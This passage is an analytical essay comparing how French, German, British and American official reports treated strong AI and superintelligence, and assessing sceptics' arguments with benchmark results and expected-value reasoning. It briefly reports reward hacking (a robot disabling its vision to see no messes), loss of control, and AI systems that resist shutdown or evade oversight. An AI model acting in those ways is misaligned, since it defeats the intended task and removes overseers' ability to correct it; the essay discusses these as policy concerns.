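Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the textbook from which most students learn AI. The French list spells his name "Stuart Russel". In 2016 he had founded a centre at Berkeley to study how to build machines that remain under human control. He thought nobody could say when human-level AI would arrive, and that researchers should therefore solve the problem of control beforehand. He was also the lead author of the paper on research priorities that accompanied the open letter of January 2015. De Ganay and Gillot had found no serious argument for that letter.

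Villani's team met the person best placed to explain that argument. It is unknown whether he did, because the report gives no dates, minutes or summaries of its hearings. There were other reasons to talk to him. He knew French research well, having held a visiting chair in Paris from 2012 to 2014. He was also campaigning against autonomous weapons, a subject of the fifth part of the mission's report. In November 2017, during the hearings, he appeared in *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny killer drones. Campaigners showed the film to diplomats at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. The conversation may have been entirely about weapons or research funding.

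Russell returned for the summit at the Collège de France on 29 March 2018, when Villani presented the report. The organisers paired him with Stéphane Mallat, a mathematician who held the institution's chair in data sciences, to discuss the limits and possibilities of neural networks. According to Cassard, Mallat said it was necessary to demystify AI, whose purpose was to answer a question from data, for example by recognising an animal in a picture or making a diagnosis. He said the difficulty is to make a learning algorithm answer correctly on new data. Cassard reported none of Russell's replies, perhaps because she was writing for Mallat's institution.

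Villani assured the parliamentary office that the experts agreed about the singularity, naming LeCun. He had heard both LeCun and Russell for his report, and both had been on his programme the week before. His witness list was broad enough that it could have supported the German commission's later statement that "experts disagree".

The summit's other foreign guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who headed the two best-known laboratories whose declared aim was general AI. Altman discussed world competition in AI with Antoine Petit, head of the national research centre CNRS. Hassabis discussed how to produce AI "champions" with Bruno Le Maire, the finance minister. LeCun and the research minister discussed how to make public research attractive. Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician whom Villani cited in his chapter on ethics, gave a solo talk on biased data and its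 effects on democracy. Judging by the titles on the programme, no session was about where Altman's and Hassabis's work might lead.

Macron closed the day by proposing a "GIEC de l'intelligence artificielle", named after the French acronym for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It would provide independent expertise from around the world and organise public debate on scientific developments. Such a panel could have changed whom governments listen to, because a permanent body would have had to represent disagreement among researchers, which a six-month mission did not have to do.

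### The nineteen German experts

The parties in the Bundestag chose the experts, roughly in proportion to their seats. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a membership list from June, lists each expert with the parliamentary group that nominated them. The Christian Democrats nominated seven experts, the Social Democrats four and every other group two.

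| Nominated by | Experts and their fields |
|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Wolfgang Ecker, chip design, at the manufacturer Infineon; Tina Klüwer, language technology, founder of a start-up; Alexander Filipović, media ethics; Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, media economics; Sebastian Wieczorek, machine learning, at the software company SAP; Susanne Dehmel, of the industry association Bitkom; Antonio Krüger, human–computer interaction, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) |
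| SPD | Sami Haddadin, robotics, Technical University of Munich; Lothar Schröder, of the trade union ver.di; Jan Kuhlen, lawyer; Lena-Sophie Müller, head of Initiative D21, a network on digital society |
| AfD | Knut Löschke, IT entrepreneur; Boris Hollas, theoretical computer science, Dresden |
| FDP | Aljoscha Burchardt, language technology, DFKI; Andrea Martin, of IBM |
| The Left | Florian Butollo, sociology of work; Katharina Zweig, effects of algorithms on society, Kaiserslautern |
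| Greens | Hannah Bast, algorithms and search engines, Freiburg; Stefan Heumann, political scientist at a think tank |

Nine of the 19 experts on the German commission were researchers and six came from business, a different balance from the French list. Ten had a technical background, and several had firsthand knowledge of current machine learning. According to Wiley Industry News' *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission* (2018), Zweig's Algorithm Accountability Lab critically examined how people handle algorithms. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* introduced Haddadin as one of Germany's leading robotics researchers.

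None of the 19 experts on the German commission was known, as Stuart Russell is, for work on general AI or on losing control of it, and none had argued publicly against the singularity, as Jean-Gabriel Ganascia had. They knew the field well but had not specialised in this question. Their statement that strong AI was "considered very unlikely" in the near or medium term is about what one would expect from such a group, since most machine-learning researchers would have said something similar in 2020.

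The experts' formal equality had limits in the project groups, where members wrote most of the report. Butollo, Zweig, Heumann and Bast are listed as deputies in every group they belonged to. The AfD and the FDP made their experts full members, so this was probably the choice of the Left and the Greens, which had few seats and gave them to their members of parliament. Each of the six parties chaired one group, and the AfD chaired the one on the media.

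Some ties between experts and parties lasted. When the Bundestag's research committee held a hearing on AI as a key technology in May 2024, the AfD again proposed Hollas, according to a footnote in the Bundestag's *Liste der Experten* (2024). A party's nomination does not make a computer scientist's judgement partisan, but every parliamentary group looked for people who could help it in the disputes it expected, about data, jobs, discrimination and German industry. A specialist in superintelligence would not have helped with any of these.

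Andreas Steier, a CDU member of the commission, described its experts as coming from business, science and society, and wrote that one of its aims was to increase the public's understanding and acceptance of AI. He saw signs of progress in a poll by Bitkom, which employed Dehmel, one of those experts. The poll was published on the day the commission presented its first results, and found that 68 per cent of Germans regarded AI mainly as an opportunity, up from 48 per cent three years before. Berg and Dehmel (2020) presented the figures in *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The poll cannot show that the commission changed anyone's mind, since few people follow such bodies. But Steier's use of it suggests that some members counted a reassured public as a result of their work, as de Ganay and Gillot had in France.

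### The guests and Heumann's talk

The Bundestag's *Executive Summary of the Final Report of the Study Commission* mentions that "numerous further experts" attended meetings of the commission and its project groups, without naming them. One was Norbert Pohlmann, a professor of computer security and board member of eco, the association of the German internet industry. On the day he appeared, eco published *Enquête Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), which stated that German business needed political support to establish itself in AI. Pohlmann wanted Germany to put AI into practice securely, successfully and in a way people could trust.

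Neither the summary nor the extracts by Schröder and Röspel mention a session on general AI or long-term risk. A guest could still have spent an hour on superintelligence in one of the 94 meetings without either text mentioning it. But the commission is unlikely to have given the subject a full session and then only a few sentences in its terminology chapter.

The commission also heard about the French inquiry from one of its own members, Heumann, who sat on the board of the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank on technology policy. In his slides, *Nationale KI-Strategien in EU und USA*, he compared other countries' AI strategies and asked how the commission should position itself. He chose three European countries for closer study: France because of its partnership with Germany and the visibility of its process, Britain because of the strength of its AI sector and the prominent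 role of its parliament, and Finland because its strategy was practical.

Heumann told his colleagues that Villani's mission had exchanged views with 400 experts worldwide, analysed policies in 15 countries, and consulted citizens at events, on an online platform and through a survey. His slides on the results cover data, efforts to attract leading scientists, experiments in labour-market policy, ecology, the four strategic sectors, and ethical requirements such as transparency and human control. They omit strong AI and the singularity, which is fair given how little Villani had written about them. Anyone who relied on the slides would not have learned that the French had considered the subject and set it aside as speculative.

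He treated Britain in the same way. He reduced a House of Lords committee's 2018 report to five points, the last being that autonomous systems should not have the power to decide to injure or kill people. He noted that the United States had a strong community of researchers and institutes working on ethical and regulatory questions, but he named none of them. That community included several institutes concerned with advanced AI, among them Russell's.

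The commission was still deciding what to add to the existing national strategies when Heumann spoke to it, and he asked whether it wanted to follow them or distinguish itself with new perspectives. One slide lists topics he thought the strategies had neglected: the definition of terms, data, the effects on democracy and public debate, security policy, applications in particular sectors, a realistic picture of each country's strengths and weaknesses, and indicators of success. He did not suggest long-term risk. The commission took up nearly all the topics he listed.

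## Were British and American reports of the same years less dismissive?

Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom all published in English, and the best-known institutes that study existential risk were in Oxford, Cambridge and California. This gives some reason to expect that officials writing in English took strong AI and superintelligence more seriously than the French and Germans did, as people who follow AI policy often suppose.

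Three British and American reports are close enough in date and kind to the French and German ones for a fair comparison. A House of Commons committee and the White House both published reports on 12 October 2016. A House of Lords committee published its report on 16 April 2018, eighteen days after Villani presented his in Paris.

The word "dismissive" can describe three different positions. An official who judges general AI to be distant is making a forecast. An official who leaves it out of policy is deciding how to spend time and money, and that decision depends on more than the forecast, as Germany's planning for an improbable pandemic shows. Calling general AI a myth goes further than either, because it implies that readers can ignore the arguments altogether.

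### The White House report

The fullest treatment of strong AI was in the US National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). An interagency subcommittee wrote the report after President Obama's science office held five public workshops on AI and received written comments from 161 people and organisations. The Council defined General AI as a notional future system whose apparently intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. The word "apparently" means that a system would not have to be conscious to meet the definition.

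The Council was more definite about timing than any of the other bodies. In the covering letter, the president's science adviser and his chief technology officer called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broadly applicable intelligence at the human level within 20 years. In the report itself, the Council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away.

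This forecast fits badly with the evidence around it. The footnote to the sentence about consensus gives expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries ahead, and 2030 was then fourteen years away. Later the Council cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which half the AI researchers thought General AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that General AI was very unlikely by 2036.

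The Council had reasons to discount such estimates. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years. Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues reviewed 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 and found that most forecasters expected General AI within 20 years of making their prediction. But the Council also cited a general review of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. That finding weakens the forecast of "not for decades" as much as the forecast of "2040".

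Unlike Villani and the German commission, the Council then explained why some people worry. It outlined Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. In the dystopian version, people can no longer understand or control the resulting machines, and at best lose power over their own future and at worst go extinct. The Council added in a footnote that such an explosion is far from certain to happen, or even to be possible, and that machine intelligence might instead keep growing gradually after passing ours. This objection is careful, since it questions the speed of the process but leaves open the possibility that machines will overtake people.

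The Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and to fund research on longer-term capabilities.

Whether this argument works depends on how much the two sets of policies overlap. They overlap considerably in research. The Council quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at one of the workshops. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot. If its makers reward it for an environment free of messes, it might disable its vision so that it finds none. Bostrom's institute had listed the same problem, known as reward hacking, among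 its four research topics for the White House. Work on it would be useful for household robots and for much more capable machines.

The overlap is smaller on what a government may demand of companies. The Council saw that monitoring would become harder if competition made laboratories secretive, but it recommended only that industry "should work with government" to keep the government informed. A government that thought the extinction scenario likely would presumably want a legal right to that information.

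### Milestones

The Council did make some long-term recommendations. It asked its subcommittee to watch for milestones on the way to General AI, keep the list of them up to date and report regularly to senior officials. It also recommended that the government follow progress in other countries and give priority to basic and long-term research, and that professional societies build up a field of AI safety engineering.

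Researchers at the workshops had suggested possible milestones. Some expected General AI to come from a gradual broadening of narrow systems, and proposed a housecleaning robot as capable as a person at all household chores. Others suggested a single method that could do work for which engineers had previously needed several methods. A third group named transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another. The Council's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French, or to write Russian poetry.

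By 2020, when the German report came out, GPT-3 was doing passable work of this kind. A government that had kept the list up to date would have had to cross off an item. The German commission had no such list, so it did not have to consider whether the field had changed during its two years of work.

Obama took a similar view in an interview with Wired. He expected general AI to be a reasonably long way off and wanted his security advisers to worry more about nearer dangers. He saw some prudence in benchmarks, because people who could see general AI coming over three or five decades would be able to "figure it out". This assumes decades of warning, which the Council's own evidence on forecasting gives little reason to expect.

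### What Americans told the White House

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies how to keep superintelligent machines safe, found the Council's report very promising. The institute's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) also reprints extracts from the written comments, several of which are as sceptical as anything in the French record.

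Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought that doomsday scenarios belong in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, wanted to demystify AI, a word de Ganay and Gillot also used in their title, and complained about the opinions of "celebrity non-experts". For the US Chamber of Commerce, Tim Day argued that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. This argument confuses consciousness with ability, a confusion that also recurs in the French discussion, although Day had no French sources.

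On the other side, Andrew Critch of MIRI argued that machine-learning researchers are used to building something and seeing what happens, and that nobody should take that approach to the final development of superintelligent machines. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, wanted public money for early work on systems that understand their users' values. Manuel Beltran of Boeing expected an AGI to have "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

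The comments from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society of AI researchers, combined doubt about superintelligence with concern about control. Stephen Smith wrote on its behalf that most researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligent AI, and that false perceptions of threat should not curtail research. He also called research on safer AI urgent, asked for a discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. The Council took up safety engineering.

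Many speakers at the workshops also put near-term problems ahead of AGI, according to the Future of Life Institute. So the Council had heard the dismissive case from respectable sources. It accepted the forecast and most of the policy conclusion, but not the view that the subject was childish.

Some readers thought the report was still too timid. The Council wrote that many people compare the promise of AI to the effect of mobile computing. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, thought AI should be compared to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he suspected that the people at the science office were too intelligent to believe the mobile computing comparison and had written it to avoid alarming the public.

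### The House of Commons committee

For *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee collected 67 written submissions, questioned 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind in London. The report's introduction has a single paragraph on general AI. In it, the committee described general AI as akin to human intelligence, said a machine would need it to understand the texts it translates, and noted a continuing debate about when anyone might achieve it and whether it was possible.

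The committee then quoted Stephen Hawking "and others", who had written in 2014 that people might be tempted to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and that doing so would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The others included Stuart Russell, whom Villani's team would hear a year or so after the committee reported. The committee neither endorsed nor disputed the warning. Its next paragraph is about robots, and its closing list of key ethical issues (verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety) does not include general AI.

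The committee also heard from people who studied existential risk. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists joint evidence from Bostrom's institute, the Cambridge centre and two allied organisations among the papers for a hearing on 24 May 2016. Owen Cotton-Barratt, from Bostrom's institute, testified that day. The committee quoted him repeatedly, including on why nobody could say how AlphaGo had outplayed the best human, on the privacy of medical records and on Britain's strength in this kind of research. In these passages, the committee treats him as an expert on governance and the Oxford and Cambridge institutes mainly as evidence that Britain was "world-leading" in thinking about AI.

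Their influence is clearest in the main recommendation. The four organisations had asked for a commission like Mary Warnock's, which examined the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the 1980s. The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would study recent and potential developments and include philosophers and lawyers as well as engineers. It would also advise the government on any regulation needed "on limits to its progression". The committee did not explain which limits it had in mind, but it did accept that some might be needed, whereas the German commission held four years later that it was neither possible nor sensible to halt the change that AI was bringing.

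The committee thought it too soon for rules covering the whole sector. Its acting chair, Tania Mathias, summed up the general attitude in a statement reprinted in Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*. She said AI had some way to go before it resembled Star Wars, "but science fiction is slowly becoming science fact".

### The House of Lords committee

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence is the best comparison with Villani because it worked in the same months. It received 223 written submissions, heard 57 witnesses, and visited DeepMind and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, neither of which is on Villani's list. Its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), defines artificial general intelligence as a machine that can think, or at least convincingly simulate all the intellectual capacities of a human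 being, and potentially surpass them. The committee added that such a machine would be intellectually indistinguishable from a person, which is odd because a machine that surpassed people would be easy to tell apart from them.

The committee then set the subject aside. It used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems unless it stated otherwise, because these had made great progress and would probably affect people most, whereas there had been "little to no progress" on general AI. For this it cited one submission, from Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist. In the summary it wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It had discussed superintelligent machines, but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

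"Real" serves much the same purpose here as "speculative" does in Villani's chapter on ethics. The Lords also heard similar evidence, with many AI researchers telling them that Hollywood and the press had frightened the public, and that attention to remote threats such as superintelligence distracted people from immediate ones. The researchers feared the kind of hostility that genetically modified crops had met in the 1990s.

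The Lords did not accept all of this. Other witnesses blamed developers, saying they had exaggerated AI's potential in order to win grants. The committee concluded that the government should not interfere in how journalists report on AI, or try to promote an entirely positive view of it. In France, de Ganay and Gillot had wanted the state to be vigilant about alarmist uses of the concept of AI. The British report is less dismissive here because the committee did not treat public fear as something for the state to correct.

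The committee also had a British precedent for its doubts. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the Science Research Council that general-purpose AI was unlikely to come within the twentieth century, if at all. The Lords included this in a history of booms and disappointments from which they drew "a note of caution". Lighthill was right that it would not come that century, but the failures of the 1970s could not establish his much bolder suggestion that it might never arrive.

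None of the recommendations in the Lords' summary concerns superintelligence. The nearest is a global summit to agree on norms for designing and using AI. The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, objected the next day in *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018). It was less concerned about the recommendations than about "what was omitted", and asked sarcastically what sort of fantasist would fear superintelligent machines.

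### The five reports compared

| Report | Term defined | Timing given | Risk named | Opposing view reported | Action recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, 2016 | General AI, "akin to human intelligence" | Left open | Dismissing highly intelligent machines may be a grave mistake (Hawking and others) | Debate over when general AI will come, and whether it can | Standing commission on AI, including any limits on its progress |
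| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | General AI, at least human level on all cognitive tasks; intelligence explosion | Very unlikely within 20 years | Loss of control, extinction at worst | Dates from 2030 to centuries away; half of surveyed researchers gave at least even odds by 2040 | Track milestones; fund long-term research; develop safety engineering |
| Villani mission, 2018 | Strong AI, in a separate booklet; singularity undefined | "Highly unlikely anytime soon" | Existential threats, in half a sentence, as "purely speculative" | Experts and citizens debate the matter, reasons not given | None on strong AI |
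| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2018 | Artificial general intelligence | No date; "little to no progress" | Superintelligence, as a fear out of proportion | Mostly witnesses who think it a distraction | None on general AI; global summit on norms for AI |
| Bundestag study commission, 2020 | Machines with human abilities, as opposed to weak AI | Very unlikely in the short or medium term | No threat to humanity in its terminology chapter or summary | Scientists disagree on how close AI can come to human abilities | None; work limited to weak AI |

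The common claim that British and American reports were less dismissive is wrong if "dismissive" means judging general AI distant. Only the Commons committee avoided a judgement about timing. The Americans made a judgement covering the longest period, while the Germans more cautiously judged only the medium term, which probably ended around 2030.

The reports divide differently on whether to leave the subject out of policy. The Lords, Villani and the German commission all left it out, for the similar reason that the systems in use were narrow. The White House did not let superintelligence drive policy but gave officials the job of watching for it. The Commons committee proposed no measure specifically for general AI, though the commission it proposed could have taken up the subject. On this point, the British and American reports of 2016 were less dismissive than the French and German ones,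 but the Lords report of 2018 was not.

Only Villani called the singularity a "myth", though de Ganay and Gillot had called the idea of an imminent superintelligence a fantasy the year before. Among the other bodies, the Lords came closest to being this dismissive, while the German commission reported a disagreement among scientists without discussing it further. In this respect the French texts differ from the German as much as from the British and American ones. The European Parliament was also less dismissive than the French texts, allowing in a February 2017 resolution on robotics that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

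The White House report was better than any other at setting out the worry before answering it, which lets readers disagree with the answer. That is more useful than quoting Hawking approvingly. But one report from one administration is weak evidence of a national habit.

### The British strategy of 2021

People who think of Britain as the country that took the risk seriously usually have in mind a later text, the National AI Strategy of September 2021. In it, the government wrote that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, meaning a general AI whose aims do not match ours. Neither Villani nor the German commission wrote anything similar, but the Lords hadn't either three years before the strategy, and GPT-3 appeared in between. A comparison of the strategy with the French report of 2018 therefore can't separate the effect of the country from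 that of the date. The German report of October 2020 is only eleven months older than the strategy, so the date explains less of that difference, although the commission had drafted much of its text before GPT-3 was widely known.

The Commons committee's record suggests that the date of a report mattered. In 2016 the committee quoted Hawking and then turned to robots. Its successor, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published *The governance of artificial intelligence* in 2023, after ChatGPT's release the previous November. That report listed twelve challenges, the last of which was "The Existential challenge".

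British opinion moved in more than one direction. Another Lords committee reported on large language models in the 2023–24 session. According to the technology news site DIGIT, its chair, Baroness Stowell, urged the government not to miss opportunities out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks", a view similar to Villani's.

By January 2026 a peer was arguing the opposite in the main chamber. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath told ministers that superintelligent AI "undoubtedly does present risks" (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). He cited the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, on a possible irreversible loss of control, and the head of the security service MI5 on autonomous systems that may evade human oversight. The House of Lords Library has also prepared a briefing on the MI5 warning, with a section on loss of control. The discussion in Germany had changed too.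 Six months earlier, the Bundestag had published the government's answer to questions about AI systems that resist being shut down, a subject its own commission had not addressed.

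## What arguments did the sceptics use, and how well do they hold?

French and German sceptics gave four main reasons for setting strong AI aside. They argued that it was far off, that the singularity was a bad forecast about machines with no will of their own, that talk of distant threats distracted from present harms, and that the story benefited the companies that told it. Advances in AI can refute the first argument, but they have less bearing on the other three, which have to be judged mostly by their logic.

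### The chatbot test

In its booklet, the Villani mission advised readers who doubted that strong AI was still very far off to have "a short discussion with the most advanced chatbot". A machine that matched people in all fields could converse as well as a person, and the best chatbot of March 2018 could not, so nobody had built strong AI. But the test does not show that strong AI was very far away, as the mission concluded, because a poor conversation does not measure how fast the technology is improving.

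Chatbots were also an odd place to look for progress in AI. Mitsuku, the most successful contest chatbot of those years, matched what people typed to patterns its author had written by hand. The important work was happening elsewhere. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that relates each word in a passage to the others, and in June 2018, three months after the booklet, OpenAI used it for the first GPT.

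Alan Turing proposed a more careful version of the mission's test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online version in which GPT-4 passed in 49.7 per cent of games and real people in only 66 per cent.

Seven years after the Villani mission offered its proof, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) contradicted it with two controlled experiments on separate groups of people. Each participant talked for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose the one they thought was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a humanlike character, participants chose it over the real person 73 per cent of the time. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instruction, 56 per cent of the time, which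 was statistically no different from how often they chose the people it was up against.

The result is weaker evidence about intelligence than it looks. Participants chose GPT-4o, which could already write software, only 21 per cent of the time, about as often as they chose ELIZA (23 per cent), a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. In the 2023 test, judges relied mainly on linguistic style and on social and emotional traits. A short chat measures manner more than ability, as was already the case in 2018.

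Broader tests are more useful. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to work out the rules and goals of small game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation published the test in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while the best models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. The best model scored 8 per cent when Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in January 2025, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2 per cent with tools.

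The mission's definition of strong AI covers "all fields", a very demanding standard that no system yet meets. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and the better model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. But strong AI is no longer "very far" away in the sense the mission meant.

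### Sceptics who did not rely on the date

Shortly before ChatGPT's release, Humm, Buxmann and Schmidt (2022) made a German version of the argument in *Grundlagen und Anwendungen von KI*. They wrote that nobody knew of any approach to strong AI, that there was therefore no evidence it would ever be possible, and that very few researchers expected it in the foreseeable future. To illustrate the limits of weak AI, they wrote that a self-driving car will never learn chess by itself and a chess program will never recognise faces. This is still true of chess programs, but it was a poor guide to the field, because within a few years companies were selling single models that could do both to some extent.

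*Künstliche Intelligenz: Chancen und Risiken*, a discussion paper by Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015), had already answered the sceptics' claim that there was no evidence that strong AI was possible. It points out that evolution produced general intelligence by blind trial and error, so it can exist, and that engineers can search faster and borrow from what evolution produced. The Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus, a charity, published the paper, and Thomas Metzinger, a well-known philosopher of mind in Mainz, was one of its six authors. The argument does not show that engineers will succeed, or when, but it shifts the burden of proof to the sceptics.

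Daniel Andler, a French mathematician and philosopher, explained a deeper objection in an interview with Florian Forestier for the *Revue Politique et Parlementaire*. He distinguishes a problem from a situation. A person in a situation notices directly which features matter, and Andler holds that intelligence consists in this ability. An engineer can build a machine that acts on the relevant features once someone has listed them, but making the list is the part that required intelligence. Andler concludes that AI can only solve problems, and that no machine will reproduce human intelligence.

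ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to what Andler had in mind, since nobody tells the player which features matter. The results make his view harder to hold but do not refute it, because the game's designers have already built a small closed world with a definite criterion for success, and nobody has done this for ordinary life. Even if he is right, a machine without any sense of a situation, in his meaning, could be better than people at designing machines, and he himself expects very powerful systems.

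### How long preparation takes

The argument that strong AI is far off justifies leaving it out of policy only if there will be time to prepare later. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist on Villani's list of people heard, had challenged this assumption before the mission began. In a 2014 article quoted by the House of Commons committee, he, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists imagined a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades, and argued that people would not simply wait for it. Russell's point is that a thirty-year forecast means little until it is compared with the time needed to prepare, and nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control machines more capable than their makers.

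He also likes to tell the story of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in a speech in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and conceived the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. This is a single, well-chosen case, and the history of AI has plenty of failed promises, but it does show that an expert's confident "never" can be unreliable.

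The best objection to Russell is that early preparation may be wasted. Much of the safety research of 2015 concerned machines that maximise a goal written down in advance, but the systems that were later built were language models trained on text. A cautious government could reasonably have feared funding research on the wrong problem. That is a reason to spend modestly on varied research rather than to spend nothing.

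### A small chance of a very large harm

Mannino and colleagues argued that superintelligence would deserve serious attention even if the sceptics were right that it is distant and uncertain. They reasoned that expensive precautions are worthwhile even at low probabilities if enough is at stake, and that people should not trust their own opinion too much where experts disagree. They wrote that it would be quite wrong to class superintelligence as science fiction, because even conservative assumptions leave a chance worth considering that machines will reach the human level this century.

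This reasoning compares risks by their expected deaths, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Mannino and colleagues gave no figures, but an example with two imaginary officials, both considering the next thirty years in Germany, can show how it works.

| | Worried official | Doubtful official |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that strong AI arrives | 10% | 1% |
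| Chance that it then kills everyone | 5% | 0.1% |
| Combined chance | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| Expected deaths among 83 million people | 415,000 | 830 |
| Expected lives saved by removing one hundredth of the risk | 4,150 | about 8 |
| Cost per life if that takes €100 million | about €24,000 | about €12 million |

German road planners put the cost of a road death at somewhat more than a million euros. By that standard, the worried official should start the programme at once and the doubtful one should refuse it, although both think strong AI is unlikely and would probably not kill anyone if it arrived.

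The pandemic scenario that the Bundestag received in 2013 assumed at least 7.5 million deaths. The analysts' lowest estimate of its frequency, once in a thousand years, gives a chance of about 3 per cent over thirty years, or some 225,000 expected deaths. That is in the same range as the worried official's figure, and the German state thought the risk worth a detailed plan.

One weakness of the method is that the two officials' estimates in the table differ by a factor of 500, and nobody can check either against a record, as an insurer can with floods. Virologists could draw on the 2003 SARS outbreak, but strong AI has no precedent. The assumption that €100 million would remove a hundredth of the risk is also a guess. The true effect might be zero, or even negative if a government's interest encouraged a race. Mannino and colleagues recognised that policy can backfire. They opposed a ban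 on risky research because the work would move to countries with lower safety standards, and instead proposed international collaboration on the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

A more philosophical objection is that very large stakes can justify anything, because even a tiny probability multiplied by a big enough harm gives a big product. Someone who always followed this reasoning would hand his wallet to a stranger who made a sufficiently outrageous threat. Bostrom himself described this puzzle in a short 2009 paper, *Pascal's Mugging*. The objection applies to Mannino and colleagues, who wanted AI among the world's priorities if the probability of harm was merely more than "infinitesimal". That threshold is too low because it would admit a great many fantasies.

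The argument is much stronger if the probability is not tiny, and there was some evidence that it was not. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) cites the survey by Müller and Bostrom that the White House had also used, and a later one by Katja Grace and colleagues. In the later survey, most machine-learning researchers thought human-level machines more likely than not by 2060, and the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. The worried official's estimate of the danger was therefore ordinary, and his dates were, if anything, cautious. Only about a fifth of the researchers Grace approached had answered, and forecasts in this field have a poor record. But to defend the doubtful official's 1 per cent, a sceptic in 2018 had to be almost certain that most of those who answered were badly wrong.

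Bostrom and his co-authors called superintelligence "speculative" in their opening sentence, the same word Villani used to justify leaving existential threats out of his chapter on ethics. They asked what a good policy would be if superintelligence came this century, without trying to show that this was probable. Their answer included putting more effort into safety research and into preventing a race in which developers neglect caution. A ministry could have ordered such a study without endorsing any forecast.

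### The exponential curve

Ganascia's *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017) made the fullest French case against the singularity, partly by challenging Kurzweil's reliance on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate the number grows 1,024-fold in twenty years, so extending the curve far enough can support almost any prediction. Ganascia argues that the curve describes only what the industry has done so far and that no law of nature guarantees it will continue, so a date predicted from it is worthless.

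Loeve (2020) asked whether Moore's law is an induction from past data or a self-fulfilling prophecy. The second explanation has considerable merit, because chip makers planned their investments to keep up with the expected doubling, assuming that their competitors would. If it is right, the trend lasts as long as companies can pay for it and physics allows it. Recent AI figures are consistent with this explanation. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This growth is still very fast, but its rate depends on what buyers spend.

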